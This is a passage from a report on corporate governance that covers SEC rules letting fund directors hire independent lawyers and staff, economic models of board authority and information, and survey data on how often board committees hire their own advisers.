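One commenter calculated that if all 1,065 funds hired a new lawyer for $25,000 a year, the total would exceed $26 million a year. The SEC had put the cost at $70,505, but that covered only the time spent recording the directors' decisions. The SEC answered that it could not predict how many boards would hire new lawyers, that some might choose to have none, and that lower payments to the previous lawyer would probably offset part of the cost. The commenter's total is probably also too high because funds in the same family often have the same directors, who could share a lawyer.

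The relative cost also depends heavily on a fund's size. For Larch Growth, a $25,000 retainer is one-fortieth of what investors would save if the lawyer helped the directors get the fee down to 0.55%. For a fund with $50 million in assets, the retainer would equal the entire saving from the same cut. Small funds had a reasonable complaint about cost, although they could avoid it by not hiring a lawyer.

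Other commenters argued that the bar's conduct rules already dealt with conflicts. The SEC agreed with the bar's task force that one lawyer should not represent both sides in litigation, but thought that the structure of funds created other situations in which directors and managers should not share a lawyer. It also pointed out that under the conduct rules the lawyer assesses whether a conflict exists before informing the client, while under Rule 0-1(a)(6) the directors get the information and judge for themselves. The difference matters because a lawyer who wants to keep a valuable client is badly placed to assess the conflict.

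The objection about choice was that a strict test could deprive directors of experienced lawyers, because large law firms have many clients. The SEC largely conceded this point when it changed the wording to "sufficiently limited". It also allowed directors to treat some managers, such as an administrator that does only routine work, as less important than others. The SEC reminded fund advisers that the condition could help them too, because courts hearing lawsuits over excessive fees had counted directors' use of independent counsel in the adviser's favor.

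### The authority to hire employees

In late 2003 regulators brought cases against fund advisers and traders. Some advisers had let favored investors move quickly in and out of funds in return for the investors keeping money in the advisers' products, and this trading harmed other shareholders. In January 2004 the SEC proposed stricter conditions for the ten exemptive rules, and it adopted them that July with two commissioners dissenting. Rule 0-1(a)(7) collected the old and new conditions under the name "fund governance standards". The last requires that the independent directors "have been authorized to hire employees and to retain advisers and experts" whom they need to carry out their duties.

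The SEC's wording lists employees separately from advisers and experts, which avoids the ambiguity of "employed by" in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC's wording also doesn't limit how many people the directors may hire, for how long, or in what profession, so it could be a model for the boards of AI developers.

Unlike Rule 10A-3, Rule 0-1(a)(7) does not specify who must pay. This probably matters less in a fund than elsewhere because a fund's board has full authority over the fund's affairs, as the SEC noted when it proposed the standards. Independent directors who hold a majority can use that authority without the fund adviser's consent.

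One reason for the provision, a division director at the SEC said, was that directors might sometimes need help from people other than the management company. The SEC expected employees and experts to help directors with matters beyond their expertise and to tell them how other funds did things. Its example was the rule that lets a fund buy newly issued securities when a broker affiliated with the fund's adviser is helping to sell them. The danger is that the fund will end up with securities the broker could not sell elsewhere. Directors must determine every quarter that the purchases followed the procedures they approved. The SEC wrote that they "may need to hire staff" for such reviews, which suit an employee better than an outside firm hired for one task because they recur.

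Commenters supported the provision. Even the Investment Company Institute, which opposed a mandatory independent chairman, favored giving directors express authority to retain experts or hire staff. Supporters agreed that boards could already hire employees but considered the amendment useful anyway. Explicit authorization at least prevents a fund adviser's executives from arguing that the directors have exceeded their powers.

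The SEC said its staff was "not aware of any costs" from the provision on hiring employees and experts, because boards typically had this authority under state law and the rule did not require them to use it. It did not predict how many boards would hire anyone. In a footnote, it acknowledged that an independent chairman might choose to hire staff, but said it had no reliable basis for estimating the expense. It did estimate the cost of another 2004 amendment, which requires funds to keep certain documents, at $9.46 per fund per year.

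The SEC said the provision would cost nothing because it did not require boards to hire anyone. The dissenting commissioners, Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, called this "tortured logic and circular reasoning". They argued that an independent chairman would probably need a staff to do the job well, and that the fund's investors would pay for it. Their criticism of the SEC's accounting is fair, because the SEC also expected "substantial benefits" for shareholders, and the provision would bring few benefits unless boards hired people and paid them. Some commenters worried about the cost of staff for small funds, and the SEC again answered that the rule did not require any hiring.

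In a footnote, Glassman and Atkins said they thought an independent chairman and the chairman's staff would inevitably depend on the fund's management, and might lose their independence of mind as a result. They cited a British review of the role of outside directors, but the passage they quoted concerns only chairmen, so it is weak evidence about staff. The concern about staff is still plausible, because an employee of Larch Growth's directors would work mostly with Larch Management's records and people, and would need the company's cooperation every week. The directors could control that employee's hiring, pay and dismissal, but they would find it harder to stop the employee from gradually losing independence while working alongside the people under review. The SEC did not respond to this point in its release.

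A separate 2003 rule came closer to requiring a permanent employee for the board. Each fund must designate a chief compliance officer, who reports directly to the board on whether the fund is following the law. Directors who want someone to examine anything else, such as the fund adviser's fee or its valuation of securities, have to rely on their authority to hire.

### The court challenge and the current text

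The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the 2004 amendments in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Chief Judge Ginsburg's opinion for the court in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* states that the Chamber challenged the requirements that at least 75% of directors, and the chairman, be independent. The case did not concern the authority to hire.

On June 21, 2005, the court ruled that the SEC had the authority to adopt both conditions and had given acceptable reasons for them, according to JURIST's *SEC mutual fund governance ruling [DC Circuit]* (2005). But it found that the SEC had not adequately considered the conditions' costs or an alternative to the independent chairman. The alternative was to have funds disclose a chairman's potential conflicts of interest, the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Reaffirms Independent Fund Oversight* reported. About a week later the SEC voted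 3–2 to keep both conditions, and the Chamber sued again.

On April 7, 2006, the court struck down both conditions because the SEC had relied on materials without giving the public a chance to comment on them. The order took effect that July. The SEC asked for further comments but did not appeal, according to the SEC's *Investment Company Governance Technical Amendments* (2026).

The two conditions nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another twenty years. The SEC removed them on August 6, 2026, and stated that the rule's other provisions "remain unchanged". The authority to hire employees is still in force with the same wording, but it has moved from paragraph (a)(7)(vii) to (a)(7)(vi).

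| Fund governance standard in the 2004 rule | First imposed on all ten exemptive rules | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of directors are independent | 2004 (a majority since 2001) | Struck down in 2006; a simple majority is enough |
| Independent directors select and nominate other independent directors | 2001 | In force |
| Any lawyer for the independent directors is independent legal counsel | 2001 | In force |
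| The chairman is independent | 2004 | Struck down in 2006 |
| The board evaluates itself and its committees every year | 2004 | In force |
| Independent directors meet on their own every quarter | 2004 | In force |
| Independent directors have authority to hire employees, advisers and experts | 2004 | In force |

No court in these two cases considered whether the SEC had justified the provision on employees, because nobody challenged it. But the rulings did change the boards whose directors would use the provision. The SEC had wanted an independent chairman partly because the chairman influences the agenda and the information that directors receive. Larch Management's chief executive may still chair Larch Growth's board, and independent directors may hold only a bare majority. The independent directors can discuss hiring an analyst at their own quarterly meeting, but the analyst would have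 to get information from a firm whose chief executive runs the full board's meetings.

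## What theory predicts about a power to hire advisers

Marlow's audit committee can hire a lawyer and Larch Growth's independent directors can hire an analyst, but in both cases management holds most of the facts. Economists have modeled this problem for many kinds of overseers and subordinates. In their models, the right to decide is of little use to an overseer who lacks information, and managers sometimes have good reason to keep the overseer uninformed.

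### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model has an overseer and a manager, and they give a board of directors and its management as an example. The two can carry out one of several projects, which look alike at first and at least one of which would be a disaster. Each side can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. The manager then recommends a project.

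An informed overseer ignores the recommendation and picks the project that is best for the overseer. An uninformed overseer accepts it, because choosing blindly risks the disaster and the manager's favorite is usually worth something to the overseer too. The manager then has real authority, even though the overseer could have rejected the recommendation.

Something like this happened at one of the 11 partly or wholly state-owned Israeli companies whose board minutes Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) analyzed in *What do Boards Really Do?*. After the company lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose a new one and then told the board. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. At another company, insiders and outsiders disagreed about assumptions that would dramatically change its accounts, and they asked the board to choose between two versions. The directors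 refused for several months and told the parties to agree among themselves. They may just have wanted to stay out of the quarrel, but an accountant of their own would at least have given them a basis for choosing.

### What better information is worth

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the overseer's expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of becoming informed

B is the best project's value to the overseer. E is the chance that the overseer is informed, and e is the chance that the manager is. α measures how closely their interests agree. When the manager's favorite project goes ahead, the overseer gets α·B on average. The first part of the formula covers cases in which the overseer knows enough to choose, and the second covers cases in which only the manager does.

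Let B be 100, α be 0.6 and e be 0.8. A board with a 10% chance of being informed (E = 0.1) can expect 53.2 before costs (10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 60). If advisers raise E to 0.5, the board can expect 74 (50 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 60).

Suppose the board in the same example gave up its formal right to overrule management, with E and e unchanged. An informed manager would always get his or her way, and the board's knowledge would matter only when the manager had none. The board would then expect 50 instead of 53.2 when E is 0.1, and 58 instead of 74 when E is 0.5. The right therefore adds 3.2 to what a poorly informed board expects and 16 to what a better informed one expects. It makes a difference only when both sides are informed, since otherwise there is no proposal to overrule or no basis for overruling it.

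However, closer oversight also gives the manager less reason to do research, because that research affects the outcome only when the board is uninformed. If e falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the board's payoff at E = 0.5 falls from 74 to 68. Effort could fall further. If the burden of each extra bit of effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, e would drop to about 0.44 and the payoff to about 63. The board would still do better than 53.2 unless e fell to about 0.11. But with e at 0.6 the gain is only 14.8, and the advisers have to cost less than that for the board to benefit.

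The gain depends heavily on how far the two sides' interests agree:

| Agreement of interests (α) | E = 0.1, e = 0.8 | E = 0.5, e = 0.8 | E = 0.5, e = 0.6 | Gain after the manager's effort falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 31.6 | 62 | 59 | 27.4 |
| 0.6 | 53.2 | 74 | 68 | 14.8 |
| 0.9 | 74.8 | 86 | 77 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 82 | 90 | 80 | −2 |

A board that can trust its managers almost completely is better off leaving decisions to them than getting independent advice, even if the advice is free. The case for independent advice is strongest when managers gain from choices that harm the company or anyone else the board is supposed to protect.

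Oversight does not always reduce effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes. In those cases, closer checking makes people behave better. The letter about Marlow's December revenue is such a case, because everyone knows that the company may not book sales early. Choosing the design of the next scanner is closer to the model, because the board needs the engineers to look for good designs as well as avoid bad ones. Technical safety involves both checking that radiation stays under a known limit and taking the initiative to find hazards that nobody has thought of.

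### Occasional advisers and permanent staff

An outside adviser raises E for one decision, while a permanent staff raises it for every decision, though probably by less. Suppose a board faces 20 technical decisions a year, each with the values in the first example. It could hire specialists for two of them, raising E to 0.5 for those two. Because managers do not expect this, their effort, e, stays at 0.8, and the total for the year is about 1,106. Or the board could employ a few generalists who give it an E of 0.3 on every decision, while e falls to 0.7. The total is then 1,188. Both totals are before salaries and fees.

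The comparison changes if two of the decisions matter ten times as much as the others. With specialists on those two, the total is about 2,438, against 2,257 with the permanent staff. But this assumes the committee knows which two they are. If it picks at random, it can expect only about 2,101. So a committee that can recognize the important decisions in advance may need only a good list of specialists. A committee that learns from management which decisions are important has a much weaker case for relying on specialists. In accounting, auditors and anonymous letters help a committee know where to look. Where a technology is new, a committee may need technical staff just to know when to call an expert.

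A permanent staff also has the advantage of speed. Aghion and Tirole show that an overseer checks less when a decision is urgent, because delay reduces the project's value. They note in a footnote that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. A committee that must first find a specialist, agree on terms and explain the business will be too late to examine many decisions that its own employees could have examined in a week.

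Aghion and Tirole, however, find an advantage in an overseer who is too busy to check everything. Managers expect little interference from such an overseer, so they put more work into their proposals. A well-staffed board cannot so easily assure managers that it will seldom interfere. It could build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, but that takes time and the patience to let smaller disagreements go.

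### Why managers may tell a strict board less

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that the board can become informed if it pays enough. In practice, the cost depends on whether managers help, for instance by telling an investigator which contracts to read. Aghion and Tirole work out when a manager would want to help. Suppose the overseer's favorite project gives the manager 60% of what the manager's own favorite would. The manager gets that 60% if the overseer becomes informed, but has an 80% chance of getting everything if the overseer stays ignorant. The manager therefore does better on average by keeping quiet. Marlow's finance chief could keep her committee's accountants uninformed without lying, by not mentioning the side letters.

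Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, which the Journal of Finance published in 2007, built a model specifically about boards. It rests on four assumptions:

- The chief executive values control and dislikes a board that takes decisions away.
- The chief executive likes advice, because it improves the outcome without taking away the decision.
- The board both advises and monitors better when it knows more.
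- The board depends on the chief executive for facts about the company.

The chief executive learns which set of projects is worth investigating and decides whether to tell the board. The directors have time to investigate only one set, so their research is useless without this information. They then try to take control of the decision, and try harder if they are more independent or better informed. If they fail, they give advice and the chief executive decides.

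The chief executive shares the information if

A ≥ p × (b − v)

Here A is the value of the better advice, and p is the increase in the chance of losing control because the board now knows more. A chief executive who loses control gives up b but recovers part of it, v, because a board that takes over chooses more sensibly when it is informed. If A is 1 and b − v is 50, the chief executive talks freely as long as doing so raises the chance of losing control by no more than two percentage points. A more independent board makes this increase larger, so above a certain level of independence the chief executive says nothing. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board, because the chief executive tells it more.

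This is a serious argument against assuming that stricter oversight is always better, but it fails in several circumstances. If chief executives care little about control, they share information even with a fully independent board. If they care a great deal, getting them to share it would require such a weak board that shareholders may prefer a fully independent one that is told nothing. The result also matters less when the board has other sources of information. For this reason, Adams and Ferreira expected the disclosure rules that followed Enron to make friendly boards less useful.

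A power to hire advisers could leave the board knowing either more or less. It makes monitoring easier, which gives managers a reason to say less, but it can also give the board facts that do not come from the chief executive. The board will probably learn more on balance if the advisers can open the test records themselves, and less if they have to rely on briefings. Permanent staff, such as full-time engineers, might also help because they would have a better idea of what information to ask for. Adams and Ferreira rule out punishing a chief executive for withholding information, partly because directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what to request.

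Another solution is to separate monitoring from advice. In Adams and Ferreira's version of the two-board system common in parts of Europe, the chief executive confides in a management board that only advises, while a fully independent supervisory board monitors. They compare the supervisory board to an American audit committee. The separation protects the flow of advice, but the monitors still hear little from a chief executive who values control highly. It also works only if the advisers do not pass on what they hear, which is hard to guarantee when the committee's members also sit on the full board.

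Some evidence supports the mechanism. Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, surveyed directors of publicly traded Swedish companies and got 502 replies. Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed by management. Among directors who worked in the company's own industry, those who mainly evaluated management felt less well informed. These are correlations between opinions, and chief executives may seek advice from the directors they already talk to. Directors were fairly satisfied with the information they got from management, rating it 4.8 on average on a scale of 1 to 6, but they are badly placed to notice what managers have left out.

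### What a seldom-used power may mean

An audit committee that has not hired an adviser in ten years may be passive or may never have needed help. Or managers may drop or fix doubtful proposals because they expect the committee to call in outsiders otherwise. The power to hire advisers would then influence what managers propose while leaving little evidence of its effect.

Formal votes have the same problem. In Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's sample, boards wholly or partly rejected the chief executive's proposal in only 2.5% of decisions. Two of the boards thought their company's proposed budget was much too large. One demanded cuts and voted against the chief executive. At the other company, the chief executive said that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it. That vote counts as agreement, even though the directors had given in. Another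 board got its chief executive to leave without a vote by telling him privately and repeatedly that it wanted someone else. He found a new job, and the company publicly thanked him. The minutes do not record what people said outside the boardroom, so the number of such cases could be higher.

Political scientists have argued over the same ambiguity in Congress's oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. Because Congress seldom held hearings about the FTC, many observers in the 1970s thought it had lost control of the agency. Weingast and Moran (1982), in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, replied that rare hearings also fit strong control, since the more effective a "club behind the door" is, the less often anyone has to use it. They tested whether the agency's choices followed its overseers' preferences. Using data from 1964 to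 1976, they found that when the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer lending law. After the 1976 election, most of the subcommittee's members changed, and it became much more conservative. Hearings and sanctions followed in 1979, while the agency was still pursuing cases its previous overseers had wanted.

This is a better test than counting hearings, but it is not conclusive. The notes in adambrown.info's *Moe* summarize another political scientist's objection that such theories show how Congress could control an agency but do not prove that it does. A change in public opinion could also have influenced both the senators and the agency.

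A similar test for board committees would look for changes in what managers do, whether or not the committee hires anyone:

| Observation | If the power is idle | If the power works as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| A more demanding director takes over the committee | Management's proposals stay the same | Proposals change, even without a new adviser |
| Management prepares a contested proposal | It goes to the committee as first drafted | Management revises it or commissions an outside review first |
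| The committee hires an adviser for the first time | Only that matter is affected | Managers also disclose more on other matters |
| Serious problems come to light years later | They are as common as at companies without the power | They are rarer |

Most of this evidence is in drafts and emails that outsiders never see. Comparing companies that hire advisers with those that don't is easier but misleading, because companies in trouble hire more advisers. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, who surveyed the research on boards, warn more generally that a board's makeup and its actions are hard to disentangle. Researchers also can't compare listed companies whose audit committees have the power with those whose committees lack it, because the exchanges require nearly all listed companies to grant it. Safety and technology committees offer a better comparison, because their boards decide whether to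 give them the power.

A threat also has to be believable. If Marlow's finance chief thinks there is a 50% chance that the committee will hire accountants and an 80% chance that they would then find the side letters, she faces a 40% risk of exposure. If she controls the email accounts and can cut the accountants' chance of finding the letters to 20%, her risk falls to 10%. A threat also works only on managers who know they have something to hide. If Marlow's engineers have not noticed that a scanner sometimes gives patients too much radiation, the possibility that the committee will hire a physicist will not make them fix it, because someone has to inspect the scanner first.

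## Surveys and filings on how often the power is used

The best figures on how often independent directors have their own advisers come from mutual funds. In an industry survey, independent directors had their own lawyer at 59% of fund groups at the end of 2024. Audit committees' use of advisers is much harder to measure because companies do not have to report whom those committees hire. A low rate would not necessarily mean the power has little effect, since managers may behave better just because a committee could hire outsiders.

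### Mutual funds

The Investment Company Institute, the fund companies' trade association, has collected data on fund boards every two years since 1995. It counts complexes, which are families of funds with the same manager. The latest results cover 188 complexes with 8,977 funds. They appear in *Overview of Fund Governance Practices, 1994–2024* (2025), by the Independent Directors Council, the part of the institute that serves fund directors.

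The survey distinguishes three arrangements. Independent directors may have their own lawyer, who works for neither the fund nor its adviser. They may rely on the fund's lawyer while the adviser uses a different one. Or the fund and its adviser may share a lawyer, and the directors have no lawyer of their own.

| End of year | Directors have their own lawyer | Directors rely on the fund's lawyer, who is not the fund adviser's | Directors have no separate lawyer |
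|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 32% | 32% | 33% |
| 2000 | 41% | 27% | 23% |
| 2006 | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| 2012 | 54% | 39% | 6% |
| 2014 | 51% | 41% | 6% |
| 2016 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| 2024 | 59% | 36% | 5% |

The industry usually quotes the first two columns together. In *The Role of the Independent Counsel to Fund Boards*, Stevens (2007), then the institute's president, told a meeting of fund lawyers that directors at about 92% of complexes had counsel separate from the fund adviser's, and that more than half of those complexes had directors with their own counsel. The combined figure is a good measure of how many directors avoid sharing a lawyer with the fund adviser, but it overstates how many have hired their own, because it includes directors who rely, sometimes only informally, on the fund's lawyer.

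The Investment Company Institute's *Overview of Fund Governance Practices, 1994–2012* treats every lawyer in the second column as independent legal counsel, but the survey answers do not quite support this. A firm that does not represent the fund adviser on fund matters may still do other work for the adviser's corporate group, and the SEC's test also counts that work. Directors who rely informally on the fund's lawyer may not be that lawyer's clients.

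It became common for directors to have their own lawyer, although no rule required it. The share of complexes where they did (first column) rose by 23 percentage points from 1998 to 2006, and by only four more from 2006 to 2024. Nine of the 23 points came by the end of 2000, before the SEC adopted its condition on directors' lawyers. In 1999, an advisory group convened by the institute had recommended that directors have a lawyer independent of the fund adviser. The institute thinks this recommendation, the SEC's rules of 2001 and 2004, and litigation against funds all helped reduce the share of directors with no separate lawyer.

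Later changes are too small to interpret with confidence. The Investment Company Institute's *Overview of Fund Governance Practices, 1994–2014* shows a three-point fall over two years, but different complexes take part each time and the wording of the question has varied. Even if the 188 complexes in the latest survey were a random sample, the margin of error on the 59% would be about seven points.

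The surveyed complexes are not a random sample, because they choose whether to take part. Each complex also counts equally, regardless of how many funds it has. Baker observed in 2001 that small funds are the most likely to do without a lawyer to save money, so the reported rates are probably too high if small complexes take part less often. The institute also has a stake in the results, which its 2012 overview presented as evidence that boards adopt good practices before regulators require them.

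The survey counts lawyers but does not measure what directors do with their advice. Critics said that fund directors routinely renewed fund advisers' contracts regardless of performance and tolerated excessive fees, both of which directors could do even with an independent lawyer advising them. Phillips (2003) defended directors against these critics in *Mutual Fund Independent Directors*, an article for the institute.

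Since 2004 the SEC's rules have also required most funds to authorize their independent directors to hire employees. The 2024 overview reports on directors' retirement ages, training and ownership of fund shares, but gives no figure for boards with employees. The Independent Directors Council's *Overview of Mutual Fund Governance* states that a fund "has no employees" and relies on the fund adviser and other firms. This general description could overlook an analyst who works for a few directors, but a directors' organization would probably have mentioned such employees if they were common. The council writes that directors often consult independent counsel and outside consultants for the yearly review of the adviser's fee. The SEC thought this kind of recurring work might justify hiring staff, but directors seem to give it to outside firms.

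### Compensation committees

Compensation committees should be the easiest to study, because companies must disclose whether the committee used a consultant. A researcher can therefore count consultants from the filings without depending on who answers a survey. To measure use of the hiring power, the count should include only consultants the committee itself retained, since a committee can also take advice from a consultant hired by management.

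The consulting firms' dispute over the independence factors in the SEC's 2012 rule suggests indirectly that committees hire consultants fairly often, since the firms would have had little reason to argue over the factors if committees rarely hired them. The dispute does not show what percentage of committees hire consultants.

Committees have the same legal power to hire lawyers as consultants, but their use of lawyers is harder to count. The disclosure requirement covers consultants, so a proxy statement that mentions no lawyer does not show that the committee had none. A count of the lawyers companies do mention would be too low by an unknown amount.

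### Audit committees

Companies publish the charters that give their audit committees the hiring power. Armour, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Board Compliance*, read the charters of audit committees and of compliance committees, which oversee whether a company obeys the law. Both kinds typically let the committee retain lawyers and other outside experts. Goodyear's and PG&E's compliance committees have this power, for example. The charter of Southwest Airlines' safety and compliance committee is weaker, allowing the committee only to consult outside counsel.

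Charters cannot show how often a committee uses the power. Companies must disclose each committee's members, directors' attendance and the outside auditor's fees, but they do not have to disclose whether the audit committee hired a law firm or what the firm charged.

Companies also have a reason not to volunteer this information. Armour and colleagues argue that companies say little about their compliance spending because investors can take it as a sign that the company has reason to worry, and not only that it takes the law seriously. That worry may lower the share price, and managers and directors often receive much of their pay in shares. The researchers searched companies' SEC filings and found no meaningful information about compliance activity. The same reasoning applies more strongly to an audit committee's advisers, since news that a committee had hired forensic accountants would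 suggest that it suspected fraud.

The hires that outsiders learn about are therefore likely to be unusual, made when a company was already in trouble. If a committee paid a lawyer for two hours of advice on a disclosure, there would be no public record of it. Stevens predicted in 2007 that independent counsel for directors would spread from funds to other companies, and Hazard and Rock had made a similar prediction about audit committees in 2004. Required filings alone are not enough to test either prediction.

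Researchers can survey committees directly, but the results depend heavily on the questions. Suppose that 2% of audit committees hire a new adviser each year, and that a hire in one year does not affect the chance of another. A survey covering the past 12 months would find a rate of 2%, while one covering the past ten years would find about 18%. Neither would distinguish a committee that keeps a lawyer on retainer from one that hired investigators once. A useful survey would record who chose the adviser, what the work was, how long it lasted and whether the same firm worked for management.

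Surveys of audit committee members have often asked about their priorities and the quality of their information rather than how often they hire advisers. The NC State ERM Initiative's *Audit Committee Member Survey* summarizes answers from about 280 members at US public companies between November 2008 and February 2009, during the financial crisis. Three-quarters had increased their "hands-on involvement" with management because of the crisis. Members tended to think their oversight was weakest where they worried about the quality of their information, including fraud and information technology. According to the summary, boards were responding by working with management to decide what information they needed. Some may also have hired advisers.

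### Demand for cybersecurity and AI expertise

Many audit committees now oversee subjects in which their members have little training. Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality surveyed 266 audit committee members, 74% of them from US public companies, for their *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2024). Of the respondents, 58% said their board's audit committee had the main responsibility for cybersecurity. About a quarter thought their committee had all the expertise it needed. Among the other 182 respondents, 44% wanted more expertise in cybersecurity and 40% wanted more in other technology.

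These figures measure demand for expertise, not the hiring of experts. A committee that wants to know more about cybersecurity could recruit a new director, send its members on a course, question the company's own security chief or hire a specialist. The report suggests that directors consider outside advisers. Deloitte has an interest in suggesting this because it sells advice to companies, but the gap in expertise its respondents described could well be real.

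In the survey, 53% of respondents said the full board was mainly responsible for AI governance, and 14% said the audit committee was. Two-thirds of those asked said their audit committee had spent too little time on AI in the past year. That figure may come from only a few dozen people, because the question seems to have gone only to members whose committee had the main responsibility. It also dates from early 2024, and boards may well spend more time on AI now.

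The audit committee has a legal right to advisers, but at most of the surveyed companies it did not have the main responsibility for AI. The full board can hire an AI specialist, but only if a majority of directors wants one.

### An optional committee that few boards adopted

It is easier to measure how boards respond when the law offers them a stronger structure but does not require it. The SEC made such an offer in its 2003 rule on the conduct of lawyers who represent companies before it. Under the rule, a lawyer who finds evidence of serious misconduct must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If they do not respond properly, the lawyer must go to the audit committee or the full board.

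Companies can instead set up a "qualified legal compliance committee" of independent directors. A lawyer who reports to this committee has done his or her duty. Phillips explains that the committee then judges whether the company's response was appropriate, which each lawyer would otherwise generally have to do. The board can create a new committee or give the job to its audit committee.

*Survey Results* (2003), a July reader poll on TheCorporateCounsel.net, a website for corporate lawyers, found little early interest in the committee. Of 171 respondents, 145 (84.8%) said that neither their company nor any client had formed one and that they did not intend to. Another 24 (14%) knew of a company that had given the role to its audit committee, and two knew of one that had used its governance or nominating committee. Some commentators had expected companies to adopt the committee because lawyers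 would find the ordinary procedure burdensome.

The poll's percentages are a poor guide to the share of companies, because respondents chose themselves and a lawyer with fifty clients could answer yes because of one. The poll also took place only six months after the SEC adopted the rule. The wording of the "no" answer is more informative. It added that respondents might reconsider if the SEC required "reporting out", meaning lawyers would have to take some cases outside the company. Whoever wrote the poll expected the committee's appeal to depend on what lawyers would have to do without one.

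Armour and colleagues provide a better count, from a database of 6,372 US public companies between 2004 and 2017. Twenty companies created a separate legal compliance committee in 2004, the peak year. By 2017 only three still had one: the trucking company ArcBest, the boat maker Brunswick and the bank Comerica. The database covers about 3,700 companies in an average year, so adoption fell from roughly 0.5% to 0.1%. These figures exclude audit committees that took on the role, which may be much more common. But adding a duty to the audit committee's charter takes almost no effort, while a separate committee needs directors' time.

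Independent directors and compliance officers told researchers that a new committee means another set of meetings, documents and reports for people who serve part-time. They thought companies would typically create one only after a severe shock, such as a scandal or an enforcement action. The rule also mainly benefited lawyers, who could pass a difficult judgment to directors, while directors got more work and responsibility. Fisch and Gentile (2003), in *The Qualified Legal Compliance Committee*, had warned that such committees were unlikely to be effective unless directors had incentives to monitor.

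### How far a survey can mislead

Armour and colleagues also counted every board committee with "compliance" in its name, including audit committees that had added the word. By 2017, 4.85% of US public companies had one. Yet PwC, an accounting firm, had reported in 2016 that 20% of companies had a separate compliance or ethics committee. Its figure came from a voluntary survey of more than 800 executives around the world, most of them compliance professionals.

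The gap could arise even if every company answered truthfully. If about 5% of companies have a compliance committee, and those companies are five times as likely as others to respond, they will make up about 21% of the responses. PwC also included private and foreign companies, so some of the difference may be real. Definitions also affect the figures. EY, another accounting firm, found that 16% of companies in the S&P 500 index of large US companies had compliance committees in 2018, but it counted any committee with some compliance work. Armour and colleagues identified committees by name and found 6.8% in 2017. A survey on audit committees' advisers could have both problems, since the committees most interested in outside advice would be the most likely to reply and each might define "adviser" differently.

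The law rewards compliance efforts, but the reward seldom depends on having a separate committee. An effective compliance program can reduce a company's criminal fine by 60% to 80%, whichever committee oversees it. Armour and colleagues read 329 agreements that public companies had made with federal prosecutors since 2001. About 35% imposed some duty on the board, but only five required a compliance committee. One of the five was with the casino company Las Vegas Sands in 2013. When the company settled another case in 2017, prosecutors gave it credit for having such a committee. Companies receive these rewards only after they are in trouble, which may explain why few boards act in advance.

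### What makes use routine

The rates below measure different things, and the last two rows show what companies disclose where the sources here give no rate.

| Practice | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fund directors have their own lawyer | 188 fund complexes, end of 2024 | 59% |
| Fund directors rely on the fund's lawyer, who is not the fund adviser's | 188 fund complexes, end of 2024 | 36% |
| Audit committee also serves as the legal compliance committee | 171 lawyers' answers about their company or any client, July 2003 | 14% |
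| Any committee with "compliance" in its name | US public companies, 2017 | 4.85% |
| Separate legal compliance committee | US public companies, 2004 | 20 companies, about 0.5% |
| Separate legal compliance committee | US public companies, 2017 | 3 companies, about 0.1% |
| Compensation committee uses a consultant | Listed companies' proxy statements | Each company discloses it |
| Audit committee hires its own adviser | Listed companies | No duty to disclose |

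Having a recurring task seems to matter most in how often a committee hires its own advisers. Fund directors have to review the fund adviser's contract every year, and compensation committees decide on executives' pay just as regularly. Audit committees have recurring work too, but the outside and internal auditors already help with it. An audit committee is likely to want another adviser mainly when it doubts what the auditors or management have told it, which may not happen for years.

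Hiring a lawyer for fund directors also has cost and legal advantages. A single board oversees all the funds at 88% of fund complexes, and the average independent director serves 61 funds, so many funds can share one lawyer's fee. The fund adviser also has a reason to accept the lawyer, because the lawyer's involvement can help the adviser defend against lawsuits over fees. The separate legal compliance committee had neither advantage, because each company had to find directors' time for it and the clearest legal benefit went to the company's lawyers.

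The effect of disclosure is less certain. Having to report a consultant every year may encourage a compensation committee to hire one, if only because shareholders would notice if it had none. But disclosure also reveals hiring that would have happened anyway, and audit committees may hire more advisers than outsiders know. There are too few kinds of committee, with too many differences between them, to tell from the figures how much each factor contributes.

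Regular work does not necessarily lead directors to hire staff, however. Fund directors have a yearly task, a permanent conflict with management and explicit authority to hire employees, yet they appear to rely on law firms and consultants, which can serve many boards and already employ the specialists they need. A board is more likely to need its own employees when the work is almost continuous, or when no outside firm can learn enough about the company from a few visits a year.

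## Internal investigations run by board committees

Companies rarely disclose which advisers their committees hire, but they sometimes publish what an internal investigation found. Committees at Enron, WorldCom, Hollinger, Wells Fargo and OpenAI each hired a law firm to find out what had gone wrong, and the results show in some detail how directors use their power to hire advisers. All five committees started work after someone had alleged or disclosed a serious problem.

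### How an investigation runs

An investigation usually starts with a specific allegation, such as the anonymous letter about Marlow Instruments' December revenue. It can also start with a question from the outside auditor, a regulator's inquiry or a newspaper story. Marlow's audit committee could hire investigators without asking the board. But its three members have already reviewed the accounts in question, so they would partly be judging their own work. The board might prefer to form a special committee, ideally including a director who joined after December.

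The board's resolution sets the special committee's mandate. If the mandate covers only whether the company booked its December sales too early, the committee's lawyers will need permission to investigate odd sales they find from the previous June. The mandate also determines whether the committee can act on its findings, for instance by suing someone, or can only make recommendations.

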